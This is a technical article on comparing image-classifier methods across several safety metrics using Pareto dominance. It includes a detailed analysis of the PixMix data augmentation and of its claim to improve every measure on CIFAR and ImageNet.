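Ranking by a single metric also lets researchers focus on one hard problem. Standard training gives zero robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so early work on such a problem may need to accept losses on other measures. On the late-2020 CIFAR-10 board of RobustBench, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 44.04%, almost 22 points below the leader. Part of that gap came from larger networks and extra data. Among networks with the same architecture and no extra data, the best reached 56.17%, so changes to the method added about 12 points. Its clean accuracy was 85.36%, about 2 points below the older network's 87.14%, so a rule that every advance must match its predecessor on every measure would have excluded it.

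The harm from focusing on one metric depends partly on whether the neglected property can be fixed later. Temperature scaling can correct much of the calibration error of robust networks after training. A representation that is worse for anomaly detection may be harder to fix, because a detector can use only the information the network has kept.

A leaderboard can also help researchers measure what its ranking leaves out. Croce and colleagues could check calibration and anomaly detection on dozens of robust networks because they had already collected them in the Model Zoo, a public library of downloadable networks.

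## Dominance, Pareto improvement and the Pareto front

Method A dominates method B if it does at least as well in every column of a results table and better in at least one. The results in those columns then give no reason to choose B. If each method does better than the other in some column, neither dominates.

To write this as a formula, reverse the sign of error rates and other metrics where lower is better, so that higher is always better. Let $f_i(A)$ be the result of method A on metric $i$. Then A dominates B if

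$$f_i(A) \ge f_i(B)\ \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad f_i(A) > f_i(B)\ \text{ for at least one } i$$

*Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (Chen, Hwang and Tsai, 2009) uses this definition, under which neither of two methods with identical results dominates the other. Authors differ on how to treat ties, which are common in published tables because results are rounded to one decimal.

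Dominance is transitive, so if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. But it leaves many pairs unranked, because A and B are incomparable whenever A is better on one metric and B on another. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* that two metrics are enough for this to happen with two classifiers on a single data set.

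### Four methods on two measures

Here is an invented comparison of a baseline and three other methods. Higher is better in both numeric columns.

| Method | Accuracy on corrupted pictures | AUROC | Dominates the baseline? | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 78 | – | no |
| A | 58 | 82 | yes | yes |
| B | 55 | 80 | yes | no |
| C | 66 | 71 | no | yes |

If we plot these as dots, with accuracy on the horizontal axis and AUROC on the vertical axis, each dot dominates every dot that is both below it and to its left. A lies above and to the right of both B and the baseline, so it dominates them. C is far to the right but low, and no other dot lies above and to the right of it, so none dominates it.

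A Pareto improvement is a method that dominates the baseline, as A and B both do. The term comes from welfare economics, where it means a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The Pareto front is the set of methods that no other method in the comparison dominates. Here it consists of A and C, which are called Pareto-optimal within that comparison. The ideal point combines the best value from each column, 66 and 82. No method here reaches it. If one did, it would be the only method on the front, except for any that tied with it exactly.

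The four methods cover all four combinations of values in the table's last two columns. B improves on the baseline in both measures but is not on the front, because A is better still. C is on the front even though its AUROC is 7 points lower than that of standard training. So showing that a method is Pareto-optimal does not show that it improves on the baseline in every measure, or vice versa.

Anyone who cares only about the listed metrics can discard any method off the front, because some method on the front dominates it. A method is off the front when another method dominates it. If that second method is off the front too, a third dominates both, and so on. The chain can't return to an earlier method, and the list is finite, so the chain ends at a method on the front.

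### One first place is enough

If one method alone has the best value on a metric, it is on the Pareto front, because a method that dominated it would have to be at least as good on that metric, and no other method is. If several methods tie for the best value, at least one of them is on the front, but the others may not be, because one tied method can dominate another.

In the ImageNet comparison of fourteen methods, this puts all six column winners on the front. One of them is $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training, which has the lowest calibration error on renditions, half a point below that of $\ell_2$ adversarial training. The $\ell_2$ method is better on the other six columns shown earlier, in most cases by a wide margin, so it would dominate the $\ell_\infty$ method if not for that half point.

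### Adding metrics or methods

Whether a method is Pareto-optimal depends on which metrics are compared. In the invented example, suppose the experimenter also measures calibration error and finds 12% for A and 9% for B. A no longer dominates B. Neither C nor the baseline dominated B before, so the added metric puts B on the front even though B itself hasn't changed.

The published ImageNet results contain a similar case. PixMix is better than AutoAugment on all six columns other than clean error, so AutoAugment is not on the Pareto front for those columns. Including clean error puts AutoAugment back on the front, because its clean error of 22.4% is the lowest in the table, compared with 22.6% for PixMix.

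Adding a metric can remove a method from the Pareto front only if another method tied with it on every earlier metric. Suppose A is on the front, and B dominates it once the new metric is added. Then B is at least as good as A on every earlier metric. If B were better on any of them, it would already have dominated A, so the two must tie on all of them.

Reporting more metrics makes a Pareto improvement over the baseline harder to achieve, even though it makes Pareto optimality easier. Each new metric gives the method another chance to do worse than the baseline, and a gain on one metric can't make up for a loss on another.

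Adding a method to a comparison can remove others from the Pareto front, but it can't put a dominated method back on it, because the method that dominated it is still in the comparison. B would be Pareto-optimal if it were compared only with the baseline, but whether B improves on the baseline doesn't depend on which other methods are included.

The choice of data sets matters in the same way. Jansen and colleagues note that one classifier can beat another on every metric on one data set but lose on some metrics on another. A strict comparison would treat each combination of metric and data set as a separate metric, so five metrics on two data sets would count as ten.

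### How many methods reach the front by chance

With enough metrics, most methods end up on the front even if their results are random. Suppose there are $n$ methods and $d$ metrics, the metrics are statistically independent of one another, no method is better than another on average, and there are no ties. Let $M(n,d)$ be the expected number of methods on the front. With one metric there is a single winner, so $M(n,1)=1$. For more metrics,

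$$M(n,d) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{M(k,d-1)}{k}$$

To derive this, we sort the methods from best to worst on the last metric. The method in place $k$ beats every method below it on that metric, so only the $k-1$ methods above can dominate it, and they do so exactly when they dominate it on the other $d-1$ metrics. Because the metrics are independent, each of the top $k$ methods is equally likely to be on the group's front for those $d-1$ metrics. That front has expected size $M(k,d-1)$, so each method has a chance of $M(k,d-1)/k$ of being on it. Summing these chances over all places gives the formula.

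*A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2021) gives the same recursion for $M(n,d)/n$, the probability that a given method is on the front. Chen and colleagues prove a closely related summation formula.

For up to eight methods, the recursion gives these values:

| Metrics | $n=1$ | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.83 | 2.08 | 2.28 | 2.45 | 2.59 | 2.72 |
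| 3 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.36 | 2.88 | 3.34 | 3.75 | 4.12 | 4.46 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.88 | 2.66 | 3.38 | 4.05 | 4.67 | 5.26 | 5.82 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.94 | 2.82 | 3.67 | 4.48 | 5.26 | 6.01 | 6.74 |

Each entry is a running sum of the row above, with the $k$-th value divided by $k$. For eight methods on five metrics, the last step is

$$1 + \frac{1.875}{2} + \frac{2.662}{3} + \frac{3.383}{4} + \frac{4.050}{5} + \frac{4.675}{6} + \frac{5.263}{7} + \frac{5.820}{8} \approx 6.74$$

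So about 6.7 of the eight methods would be on the front by luck alone. With fourteen methods and seven metrics, the figure is 12.9.

As the number of methods grows, a smaller share of them is expected to be on the front. With 100 methods and five metrics, the expected number is about 44. Jacobovic and Zuk show that, in the limit of very many methods, the chance that a given method is on the front tends to 1 if the number of metrics grows faster than the natural logarithm of the number of methods, and to 0 if it grows more slowly. This is only a rough guide for small tables, but for 14 methods the logarithm is about 2.6, and safety comparisons usually have more metrics than that.

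Real metrics are not independent. If they all rose and fell together, one method would be best on every metric and the front would have one member. The front is larger than the recursion gives when a gain on one metric tends to come with a loss on another. Chen and colleagues calculate that about 95 of 100 random points are on the front when six coordinates are negatively related, while the recursion gives about 59 for six independent ones. They also point out that the front is most useful for choosing when it is small compared with the sample.

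A Pareto improvement is much harder to get by luck than a place on the front. Under the same assumptions, a method has a one in two chance of beating the baseline on each metric, so its chance of beating it on all five is $1/2^5$, or about 3%. Its chance of being on the front among eight methods is 84%. On seven metrics, the chance of beating the baseline on all of them is 1 in 128, so thirteen methods would be expected to produce about 0.1 Pareto improvements. In the ImageNet table, AutoAugment and Noise2Net both beat the baseline in all seven columns shown, which is unlikely to be luck. The result is less impressive than a 1 in 128 chance implies, though, because the baseline is weak, ranking between 8th and 14th in every column.

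### Dominance with a tolerance

Half a point of calibration error can keep a method on the front because strict dominance treats any difference, however small, as decisive. A common remedy is to allow a tolerance, written $\varepsilon$. Method A $\varepsilon$-dominates B if

$$f_i(A) \ge f_i(B) - \varepsilon_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

so A may be slightly worse than B, by at most $\varepsilon_i$ on metric $i$. *Stochastic convergence of random search to fixed size Pareto set approximations* (2007) allows a separate tolerance for each metric. Classifier comparisons need that freedom, since their metrics have no common unit. One natural choice is the amount by which a metric varies between training runs.

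With a tolerance of 0.5 points on every metric, $\ell_2$ adversarial training $\varepsilon$-dominates the $\ell_\infty$ version on the seven columns shown, and PixMix $\varepsilon$-dominates AutoAugment. The $\ell_\infty$ version and AutoAugment are still Pareto-optimal. *The Cone epsilon-Dominance* (2020) also has a plot of Pareto-optimal points that other points $\varepsilon$-dominate.

*Multi-objective Influence Diagrams* (2012) defines a multiplicative version by the condition $(1+\varepsilon)f_i(A) \ge f_i(B)$ for positive scores. It suits classifiers badly because the result can depend on whether the table lists accuracy or error. With a tolerance of 2%, an accuracy of 98% is close enough to 99%, but the corresponding error rates of 2% and 1% are too far apart, since one is double the other.

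With a tolerance, the relation is no longer transitive. Suppose that B is 0.4 points behind A on some metric, C is 0.4 points behind B, and all three tie on the rest. With a tolerance of 0.5, C $\varepsilon$-dominates B and B $\varepsilon$-dominates A, but C does not $\varepsilon$-dominate A because it is 0.8 points behind. Two methods can also $\varepsilon$-dominate each other, so it would be a mistake to delete every method that another one $\varepsilon$-dominates, because that could delete both.

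The tolerance also gives an exact meaning to "near Pareto-optimal", a phrase that Hendrycks and colleagues use for PixMix. There are two candidates, and they can differ a lot. Under the weaker one, a method is near the front if no other method beats it by more than $\varepsilon$ on every metric at once. The smallest tolerance for which this holds is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{front}}(A) = \max_{B}\ \min_{i}\ \big(f_i(B) - f_i(A)\big)$$

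where $B$ runs over all methods, including A itself, so the value is never negative.

The stronger meaning follows from a standard way to judge a set of solutions. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), a set approximates the front to within $\varepsilon$ if, for every point on the front, some member of the set is at most $\varepsilon$ worse on each metric. Now let the set contain only method A. For every metric, some method on the front has the best value, so A must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best value on every metric. The tolerance it needs is therefore its largest gap to the ideal point $f^*$:

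$$\varepsilon_{\text{ideal}}(A) = \max_i\ \big(f_i^* - f_i(A)\big)$$

For the invented example, with the same tolerance on both measures, the two values are:

| Method | Gap to the front | Largest gap to the ideal point |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 16 |
| A | 0 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 11 |
| C | 0 | 11 |

B is 3 points behind A on accuracy and 2 points behind on AUROC, so a tolerance of 2 is enough to put it near the front, but it is still 11 points below the best accuracy. C is on the front, but its AUROC also leaves it 11 points from the ideal point. Adding metrics can never increase the gap to the front, because the formula takes a minimum over metrics, and it can never reduce the gap to the ideal point. With many metrics, the weaker claim that a method is near the front therefore means almost nothing, while the stronger claim that it is near the ideal point is hard to satisfy. An author who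 calls a method near Pareto-optimal should state the tolerance and which of the two gaps it refers to.

### Is it a defect that the front names no winner?

Even a perfectly measured front usually leaves several methods to choose from. Chen and colleagues give the example of a traveller who wants a cheap hotel near the beach. A search engine can remove any hotel if another is at least as cheap and at least as close, and better on one of the two, but the traveller still has to decide how much more to pay for a shorter walk.

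*Fast Linear Expected-Time Algorithms for Computing Maxima and Convex Hulls* (Bentley, Clarkson and Levine, 1993) describes an almanac that rated 329 American metropolitan areas on nine criteria, such as climate, housing and health care, and ranked them by the plain sum of the ratings. Other analysts found that by changing the weights they could put any of 134 areas first and any of 150 last, so the published winner came first largely because the criteria were weighted equally. Those analysts compared the areas by dominance instead, which Bentley and colleagues describe as a more natural method.

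The best argument for stopping at the front is that dominance matches what all users can agree on. If A is at least as good as B on every metric, everyone who never prefers a worse result will accept A in place of B. If B is ahead on even one metric, a user who cares only about that metric will prefer B. So any rule that ranks incomparable methods contradicts some possible user's preferences. Jansen and colleagues add that the choice of rule can heavily influence the ranking, and that under some rules based on average ranks, adding another classifier can reverse the order of two already compared. They conclude that researchers should avoid aggregating results into a ranking unless the problem itself determines the rule, and should accept that some classifiers are incomparable.

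The weakness of this argument is that "some possible user" includes people who probably don't exist. To prefer $\ell_\infty$ over $\ell_2$ adversarial training on the seven ImageNet columns, someone would have to care more about half a point of calibration error on renditions than about 8.3 points of clean error, 7.1 points of mCE and 9.1 points of AUROC, among other losses. Keeping both methods on the list does little to respect anyone's values and makes more work for the person who has to choose.

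Jansen and colleagues look for an ordering that ranks more pairs of classifiers than Pareto dominance does, without fixing a single set of weights. They use the fact that, for some metrics, the size of a difference is meaningful as well as its direction. They consider every utility function consistent with this information, and rank one classifier above another only if its expected utility across data sets is at least as high under all of these functions. A further setting excludes utility functions that give almost no value to a real difference, which makes more pairs comparable, though some remain incomparable.

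So someone who publishes a table without knowing who will use it can reasonably stop at the front. Someone who has to pick a network needs to go further, but often doesn't need a full set of weights. If combined value is a weighted sum, a user can rule out the $\ell_\infty$ method by judging only that one point of calibration error on renditions is worth less than 18 points of AUROC. Choosing between EDSR and PixMix is harder, because EDSR is 6.5 points better on mFR and PixMix is 14 points better on AUROC. A user who needs steady predictions on video could reasonably disagree with one who needs to detect unfamiliar objects.

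## PixMix and the claim of improvement on every measure

PixMix beats the baseline in every column of the ImageNet table, as Hendrycks and colleagues designed it to do. They presented it at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2022 and claimed it was the first method to improve all the safety measures.

### How PixMix alters a picture

PixMix blends training pictures with pictures from a fixed collection called the mixing set. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 14,230 fractals, patterns whose detail repeats at different scales, from curated collections on the art website DeviantArt. They added 4,700 feature visualisations from OpenAI Microscope, a public library. A feature visualisation is an image that a program has adjusted to make one unit in a trained network respond as strongly as possible.

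They chose these pictures for their structural complexity. Random noise is unpredictable but has no organisation, while a fractal is highly organised. In their view, earlier augmentations made training images more varied or noisier but rarely more complex in this sense.

The program alters each training picture as follows:

1. With a probability of one half, it applies a random standard operation, such as a rotation. Otherwise it leaves the picture alone.
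2. It draws a number of mixing rounds between 0 and $k$, where $k$ is usually 4.
3. In each round, it picks either a freshly altered copy of the original picture or a picture from the mixing set, and blends it into the current picture.
4. It chooses at random whether to blend by addition or by multiplication.
5. It gives the result the label of the original picture.

If $x$ is a colour value in the current picture and $m$ the matching value in the other one, the two kinds of blending are roughly

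$$x \leftarrow a x + b m \qquad \text{or} \qquad x \leftarrow x^{a}\, m^{b}$$

The program draws $a$ and $b$ at random, and a parameter $\beta$ controls their distribution. Suppose $x$ is 0.8, $m$ is 0.2, $a$ is 0.7 and $b$ is 0.4. Addition gives 0.64 and multiplication gives 0.45, so a dark patch of a fractal darkens the picture more under multiplication. Unlike Mixup's two weights, $a$ and $b$ don't always sum to 1, though *LayerMix* (Ahmad, Morle and Rahimi, 2025) points out that they do on average.

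With $k = 4$ there are two rounds on average, and one picture in five goes through none. If the choice in step 3 is a fair coin toss, the share of training pictures that contain nothing from the mixing set is

$$\tfrac{1}{5}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{16}\right) \approx 39\%$$

The label can stay the same because a fractal belongs to none of the classes. A picture of a bird with a fractal blended into it is still a picture of a bird. Mixup, however, can blend a picture of a bird with one of a cat, so it has to split the label between the two classes.

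PixMix also adds fairly little training time. In *IPMix*, Huang, Bao and colleagues (2023) timed several augmentations on the same machine. Each pass through the training data took about 15% longer with PixMix than with standard training, and about 27% longer with AugMix.

### Where the gains come from

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a network with 40 layers that are four times the usual width, for 100 passes through the data. For ImageNet, they took a ResNet-50 already trained on the task and trained it for another 90 passes with each method, because augmentations may need longer training to show their full effect. The exact settings of PixMix matter little. Across nine combinations of $k$ and $\beta$ on CIFAR-100, the mCE stayed between 30.5 and 31.6.

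To see what the pictures contribute, they replaced the mixing set with others. In one variant they used no outside pictures at all, and the program only blended each picture with altered copies of itself. These are the CIFAR-100 results:

| Mixing set | Clean error | mCE | PGD error | RMS calibration error, corrupted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no PixMix | 21.3 | 50.0 | 96.8 | 31.2 | 77.7 |
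| Altered copies only | 19.9 | 34.1 | 96.7 | 15.5 | 86.5 |
| Overlapping squares | 21.3 | 36.2 | 94.1 | 15.8 | 81.8 |
| Noise with some statistics of photographs | 20.7 | 36.1 | 94.4 | 15.9 | 85.8 |
| Output of an untrained image generator | 20.4 | 37.3 | 97.0 | 14.9 | 83.7 |
| FractalDB, black-and-white fractals | 20.3 | 33.9 | 98.2 | 12.0 | 82.5 |
| 300,000 photographs from the web | 19.6 | 34.5 | 94.7 | 12.9 | 86.2 |
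| DeviantArt fractals | 20.3 | 32.3 | 95.5 | 8.7 | 88.9 |
| Feature visualisations | 21.5 | 30.3 | 91.5 | 9.9 | 88.1 |
| Both (the standard PixMix) | 20.3 | 30.5 | 92.9 | 8.1 | 89.3 |

Most of PixMix's improvement over the baseline doesn't depend on its mixing set of outside pictures. Blending images only with altered copies of themselves lowers mCE by 15.9 points, compared with 19.5 for full PixMix, and raises AUROC by 8.8 points, compared with 11.6. Adversarial error is the exception, falling by only 0.1 points without the mixing set and by 3.9 with it.

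The kind of picture matters too. The five mixing sets from earlier work all give a lower AUROC than using no outside pictures, and only FractalDB gives a lower mCE. Hendrycks and colleagues take this as a sign that structural complexity is important. That is plausible, but the sets also differ in colour, variety and how carefully people chose the pictures, so the comparison can't isolate complexity as the cause.

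Huang and colleagues ran a similar test with IPMix, their successor to PixMix, which blends pictures in more ways. They tried six mixing sets, including FractalDB and overlapping squares, and the mCE on CIFAR-100 stayed between 28.4 and 29.2. So the advantage of DeviantArt fractals for corruption robustness may depend on how they are blended.

Another concern is that the feature visualisations come from networks that other people trained, mostly on ImageNet, so some of what those networks learned could leak into the new one through the pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by using only visualisations from a network with the same architecture and training data as the new one. The mCE was 64.3, slightly better than the 65.8 of the standard mixing set, so knowledge from larger or different networks can't explain the gain. The test doesn't rule out leakage on CIFAR, where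 an ImageNet network has been trained on far more photographs than the new network. But fractals alone still reduce the CIFAR-100 mCE to 32.3.

Artists hold the copyright in some of the DeviantArt fractals. Matsuo, Hayamizu and colleagues (2025), in *MoireDB*, therefore generated 14,230 moiré patterns from a formula and put them through the PixMix pipeline. On CIFAR-100 the moiré patterns gave an mCE of 30.9, against 30.3 for feature visualisations and 33.3 for fractals in the same comparison. Adversarial error was 95.4, worse than with either of those sets (92.3 and 93.2). Two other formula-generated sets had an adversarial error of 98.5, worse than the baseline. Anyone who swaps the mixing set for legal reasons should therefore measure adversarial robustness again, even if the mCE is still good.

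Changes to the pipeline involve trade-offs as well. When Hendrycks and colleagues blended only with the mixing set, not with altered copies, calibration error fell from 8.1 to 6.0, but adversarial error rose from 92.9 to 94.2. When they recomputed the feature visualisations for the network during training, adversarial error fell to 90.6, but calibration error rose to 12.7. Each of the three versions, including the standard one, is worse than each of the others on at least one of the five measures.

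### Eight methods on CIFAR-100

Hendrycks and colleagues compare PixMix with the baseline and six other methods on CIFAR-100. The last column of this table comes from checking every pair of methods for dominance.

| Method | mCE | mFR | PGD error | RMS calibration error, corrupted | AUROC | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.0 | 10.7 | 96.8 | 31.2 | 77.7 | AugMix, PixMix |
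| Cutout | 51.5 | 11.9 | 98.5 | 31.1 | 74.3 | AutoAugment, AugMix, Outlier Exposure, PixMix |
| Mixup | 48.0 | 9.5 | 97.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 | PixMix |
| CutMix | 51.5 | 12.0 | 97.0 | 29.3 | 74.4 | AugMix, PixMix |
| AutoAugment | 47.0 | 11.2 | 98.1 | 24.9 | 80.4 | AugMix, PixMix |
| AugMix | 35.4 | 6.5 | 95.6 | 18.8 | 84.9 | PixMix |
| Outlier Exposure | 51.5 | 11.3 | 97.2 | 15.2 | 90.3 | none |
| PixMix | 30.5 | 5.7 | 92.9 | 8.1 | 89.3 | none |

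The eight methods form 28 pairs, and one method dominates the other in 12 of them. PixMix is the dominant method in six of those pairs, AugMix in four, and AutoAugment and Outlier Exposure in one each.

Some of the other 16 pairs are incomparable only because of tiny differences. The baseline beats Cutout by 1.2 to 3.4 points on four measures, but Cutout's calibration error is 0.1 points lower. CutMix ties with Cutout on mCE and beats it on three measures, but its flip rate is 0.1 points higher. The comparison of AugMix with Mixup is more informative, because AugMix is better on four measures but Mixup has a much lower calibration error (13.0 against 18.8).

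The front consists of PixMix and Outlier Exposure. If the results were random and the measures independent, we would expect about 6.7 of the eight methods to be on it, so a front of only two is evidence in PixMix's favor. The same two methods form the front on CIFAR-10.

Outlier Exposure is on the CIFAR-100 front because its AUROC is one point higher than PixMix's. PixMix is better on every other measure, including mCE, where it leads by 21 points. Outlier Exposure's lead in anomaly detection depends on the metric. The appendix of the PixMix paper also reports AUPR, on which PixMix scores 70.9 and Outlier Exposure 66.2. If the table above used AUPR instead of AUROC, PixMix would dominate all seven other methods. On CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure leads on both metrics, with an AUROC of 98.4 against 97.0 and an AUPR of 92.5 against 88.4.

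Hendrycks and colleagues credit PixMix with coming close to Outlier Exposure without a large collection of known outliers. That's fair, although PixMix needs its own collection of almost 19,000 outside pictures.

The paper contains a few inconsistent numbers. For Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-100, the appendix gives an mCE of 50.3, an adversarial error of 97.0 and a calibration error of 13.8, all slightly better than in the main text. With those values, Outlier Exposure also dominates CutMix, but the Pareto front stays the same. The baseline's adversarial error is 96.5 in one table and 96.8 in the others, and AugMix's is lower than both.

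If we add clean error as a sixth column, AutoAugment joins the front, because its 19.6% is the lowest of the eight, compared with 20.3% for PixMix. But the PixMix variant that uses web photographs also reaches 19.6%, and it beats AutoAugment on all five safety measures. Someone who cares about clean accuracy could use that variant and give up some of the standard version's robustness and calibration.

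### Was PixMix the first?

Hendrycks and colleagues write that every method other than PixMix does worse than the baseline on at least one metric. The CIFAR-100 table they refer to shows this for Cutout, Mixup and CutMix, but it leaves out AugMix. For ImageNet, they call PixMix "the first augmentation method with a Pareto improvement over the baseline".

The paper's full results are enough to check this claim. The next table counts the columns in which each method does worse than the baseline, out of 11 for each CIFAR data set and 12 for ImageNet, including clean error. The counts are calculated from the published numbers and don't appear in the paper.

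| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Mixup | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| CutMix | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| AutoAugment | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| AugMix | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 4 | 6 | – |
| SIN | – | – | 1 |
| PixMix | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The claim holds on CIFAR-10. Among the earlier methods, AugMix comes closest to beating the baseline on every measure there, but it lowers the AUROC from 91.9 to 89.2 and the AUPR from 70.9 to 61.5. The claim fails on CIFAR-100, where AugMix beats the baseline in all 11 columns, and on ImageNet, where AutoAugment and AugMix, both older than PixMix, beat it in all 12. SIN is worse than the ImageNet baseline only on clean error, so it would be a third earlier method to improve on every measure if only the safety measures counted.

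Elsewhere, Hendrycks and colleagues say that PixMix is the first method to improve all the measures "substantially". That wording is easier to defend on CIFAR-100, where AugMix lowers adversarial error by only 1.2 points, although PixMix's own gain of 3.9 points isn't large either. The claim still doesn't hold on ImageNet, where AutoAugment's smallest gain in any safety column is 1.9 points and PixMix's is 2.0.

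Later results support this. Huang and colleagues trained ImageNet networks with several of these methods for 180 epochs and reported nine columns of results. AugMix beat the baseline in all nine, and so did AugMax, a 2021 method that searches for the most damaging AugMix blends.

The tables do support the narrower claim that PixMix is the only method in the comparison that never does worse than the baseline on any of the three data sets, and that its gains are usually the largest. AugMix might have come closer if Hendrycks and colleagues had trained it with its extra loss term.

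### Fourteen methods on ImageNet

The main ImageNet table compares eight methods: the baseline, PixMix, SIN and five other augmentations. Three of them are on the Pareto front. AutoAugment has the lowest clean error, SIN has the lowest error on renditions, and PixMix is best or tied for best in the other ten columns.

The appendix adds the six methods that train on noise or attacks, and the front grows to eight of the fourteen methods: AutoAugment, SIN, PixMix, ANT, Noise2Net, EDSR and both versions of adversarial training. The $\ell_\infty$ version is on the front despite its clean error of 45.5%.

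SIN and ANT are on this front, though neither is best in any column. Only Noise2Net has a lower error on renditions than SIN, but its mCE is 0.7 points higher than SIN's. Only PixMix and EDSR have a lower mCE than ANT, but PixMix changes its predictions more often than ANT does, and EDSR is worse at detecting anomalies.

PixMix dominates all six methods that are not on the Pareto front: the baseline, Cutout, Mixup, CutMix, AugMix and Speckle. Speckle narrowly misses the front, with an mFR of 51.2 against PixMix's 51.1. Noise2Net is the fourth method to beat the baseline in all 12 columns, after AutoAugment, AugMix and PixMix.

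Hendrycks and colleagues also break the flip rate down by kind of change, which shows why they kept the noise-based methods apart. Two of the ten kinds of change in ImageNet-P are noise. Speckle lowers the average flip rate on those two from 58.5 to 33, but on the other eight only from about 58 to 56, so it mostly helps with noise similar to its own training noise.

The same breakdown casts doubt on another statement in the paper, that PixMix has the steadiest predictions of all the methods once the noise categories are left out. The table has no row for PixMix, but its overall mFR is 51.1, so a lower average on the eight other kinds of change means a higher flip rate on noise. EDSR averages about 47 on those eight. If PixMix beat that, its flip rate on noise would have to be about 68 or more, which is worse than the baseline's 58.5 and hard to believe of a method that does so well on noisy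 pictures in ImageNet-C. If it beat the $\ell_2$ adversarially trained network, which averages about 30, its flip rate on noise would have to be more than 130.

A good part of PixMix's improvement on corrupted images also comes from noise, even though it doesn't add noise during training. Its mCE is 12.4 points below the baseline's. The three noise corruptions improve by an average of 27 points and contribute 44% of that gain, although they are only a fifth of the test. The four kinds of blur improve by an average of less than 4 points. A user whose pictures are mainly blurred should therefore expect a much smaller improvement than 12.4 points, though this doesn't make it wrong to treat noise-based methods separately.

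Hendrycks and colleagues say they call PixMix "near Pareto-optimal" because it is usually first and occasionally second. This describes closeness to the ideal point, which is the best result on every measure. By the usual definition, PixMix is fully Pareto-optimal in both ImageNet comparisons, including the larger one.

Whether PixMix is "near" the ideal depends a good deal on which methods are in the table. Among the eight main methods, its largest gap to the best value in any column is 1.6 points, for errors on renditions. Among all fourteen, it is 21.9 points behind the $\ell_2$ adversarially trained network on mFR and 34.3 points behind on mT5D, a second metric for prediction consistency. However, that network has a clean error of 37.2%, which few people would accept to get those values. Without the two adversarially trained networks, PixMix's largest gap is 6.5 points, to EDSR's mFR.

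### IPMix and later methods

Huang and colleagues first tried combining existing augmentations. On CIFAR-100, AugMix alone had an mCE of 33.3. Applying Mixup and CutMix on top raised it to 50.1, no better than standard training. Calibration error on clean pictures was 25.6, compared with 14.6 for the baseline. They concluded that the combined changes distort the pictures too much and that mixing labels makes the results worse.

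IPMix therefore leaves the label unchanged, as PixMix does, but mixes the pictures more carefully. It makes three altered versions of each picture, averages them with random weights and blends the result with the original. Each version gets either a few ordinary operations or a few blends, over the whole picture or over a patch. About half of the blends use a fractal, and the rest use an altered copy of the original picture. Besides adding and multiplying, IPMix can blend two pictures with a random mask that takes some pixels from each. The masks seem to help, since the mCE on CIFAR-100 was 31.0 with only addition and multiplication, close to PixMix's 31.1 in the same experiments, and 28.6 with all the blending methods.

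On ImageNet, IPMix beats PixMix in every column of the main comparison:

| Metric | Better | Baseline | AugMix | PixMix | IPMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | lower | 23.9 | 22.6 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| mCE | lower | 78.6 | 68.5 | 65.4 | 63.0 |
| Error on renditions | lower | 64.0 | 61.8 | 59.8 | 57.4 |
| mFR | lower | 57.7 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 48.5 |
| RMS calibration error, corrupted | lower | 12.0 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
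| RMS calibration error, renditions | lower | 19.9 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 7.0 |
| RMS calibration error, ImageNet-A | lower | 47.0 | 43.5 | 44.0 | 30.0 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-A | higher | 2.2 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| AUPR on ImageNet-O | higher | 16.2 | 17.4 | 17.3 | 18.2 |

ImageNet-A consists of photographs that are unusually hard for networks to classify, and ImageNet-O consists of pictures from classes outside ImageNet's thousand. Huang and colleagues list both under anomaly detection, but only ImageNet-O tests it in the usual sense. PixMix no longer dominates AugMix here, because AugMix is slightly better in two columns. The Pareto front consists of IPMix and CutMix, and CutMix has an accuracy of 7.2 on ImageNet-A.

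PixMix does better than IPMix on some of the measures that Huang and colleagues report. It has a lower error on a second set of ImageNet corruptions (47.1 against 47.9) and a slightly higher accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set (65.8 against 65.6). They report no anomaly detection results on CIFAR, so the two methods can't be compared on all five measures there. IPMix's calibration error of 2.8 on CIFAR-100 should be compared with PixMix's 7.0 rather than the 8.1 that the PixMix paper also reports, because the baseline value given beside the 2.8, 14.6, is the one for clean pictures.

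PixMix also lowered mCE on other networks in these experiments. Huang and colleagues used each method to train four convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNets, on CIFAR-100. The mCE was between 48.5 and 51.4 with the baseline and between 28.3 and 31.4 with PixMix.

PixMix did much worse on a small vision transformer, a newer design that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. It raised clean error from 19.5% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 40.1% to 48.7% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 it also raised the mCE from 27.7 to 33 and apparently made the predictions less steady, though the paper seems to have swapped the headings for consistency and adversarial error. PixMix did have the lowest calibration error of all the methods on both data sets. AugMix and IPMix improved every safety measure in these tests.

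So PixMix no longer improved every measure on CIFAR-10 when the network was changed. This result may not generalize, because transformers do poorly when trained on only 50,000 small images, as the baseline's 40.1% error on CIFAR-100 shows. Huang and colleagues say that their transformer results need further testing. The results might be quite different with a large pretrained transformer.

More recent methods still add fractals to pictures, but in different ways. LayerMix alters each picture using a single, randomly chosen type of operation, and alters the fractals too. Ahmad and colleagues report that it improves accuracy, robustness, calibration and consistency, but they do not claim a gain in anomaly detection in their abstract.

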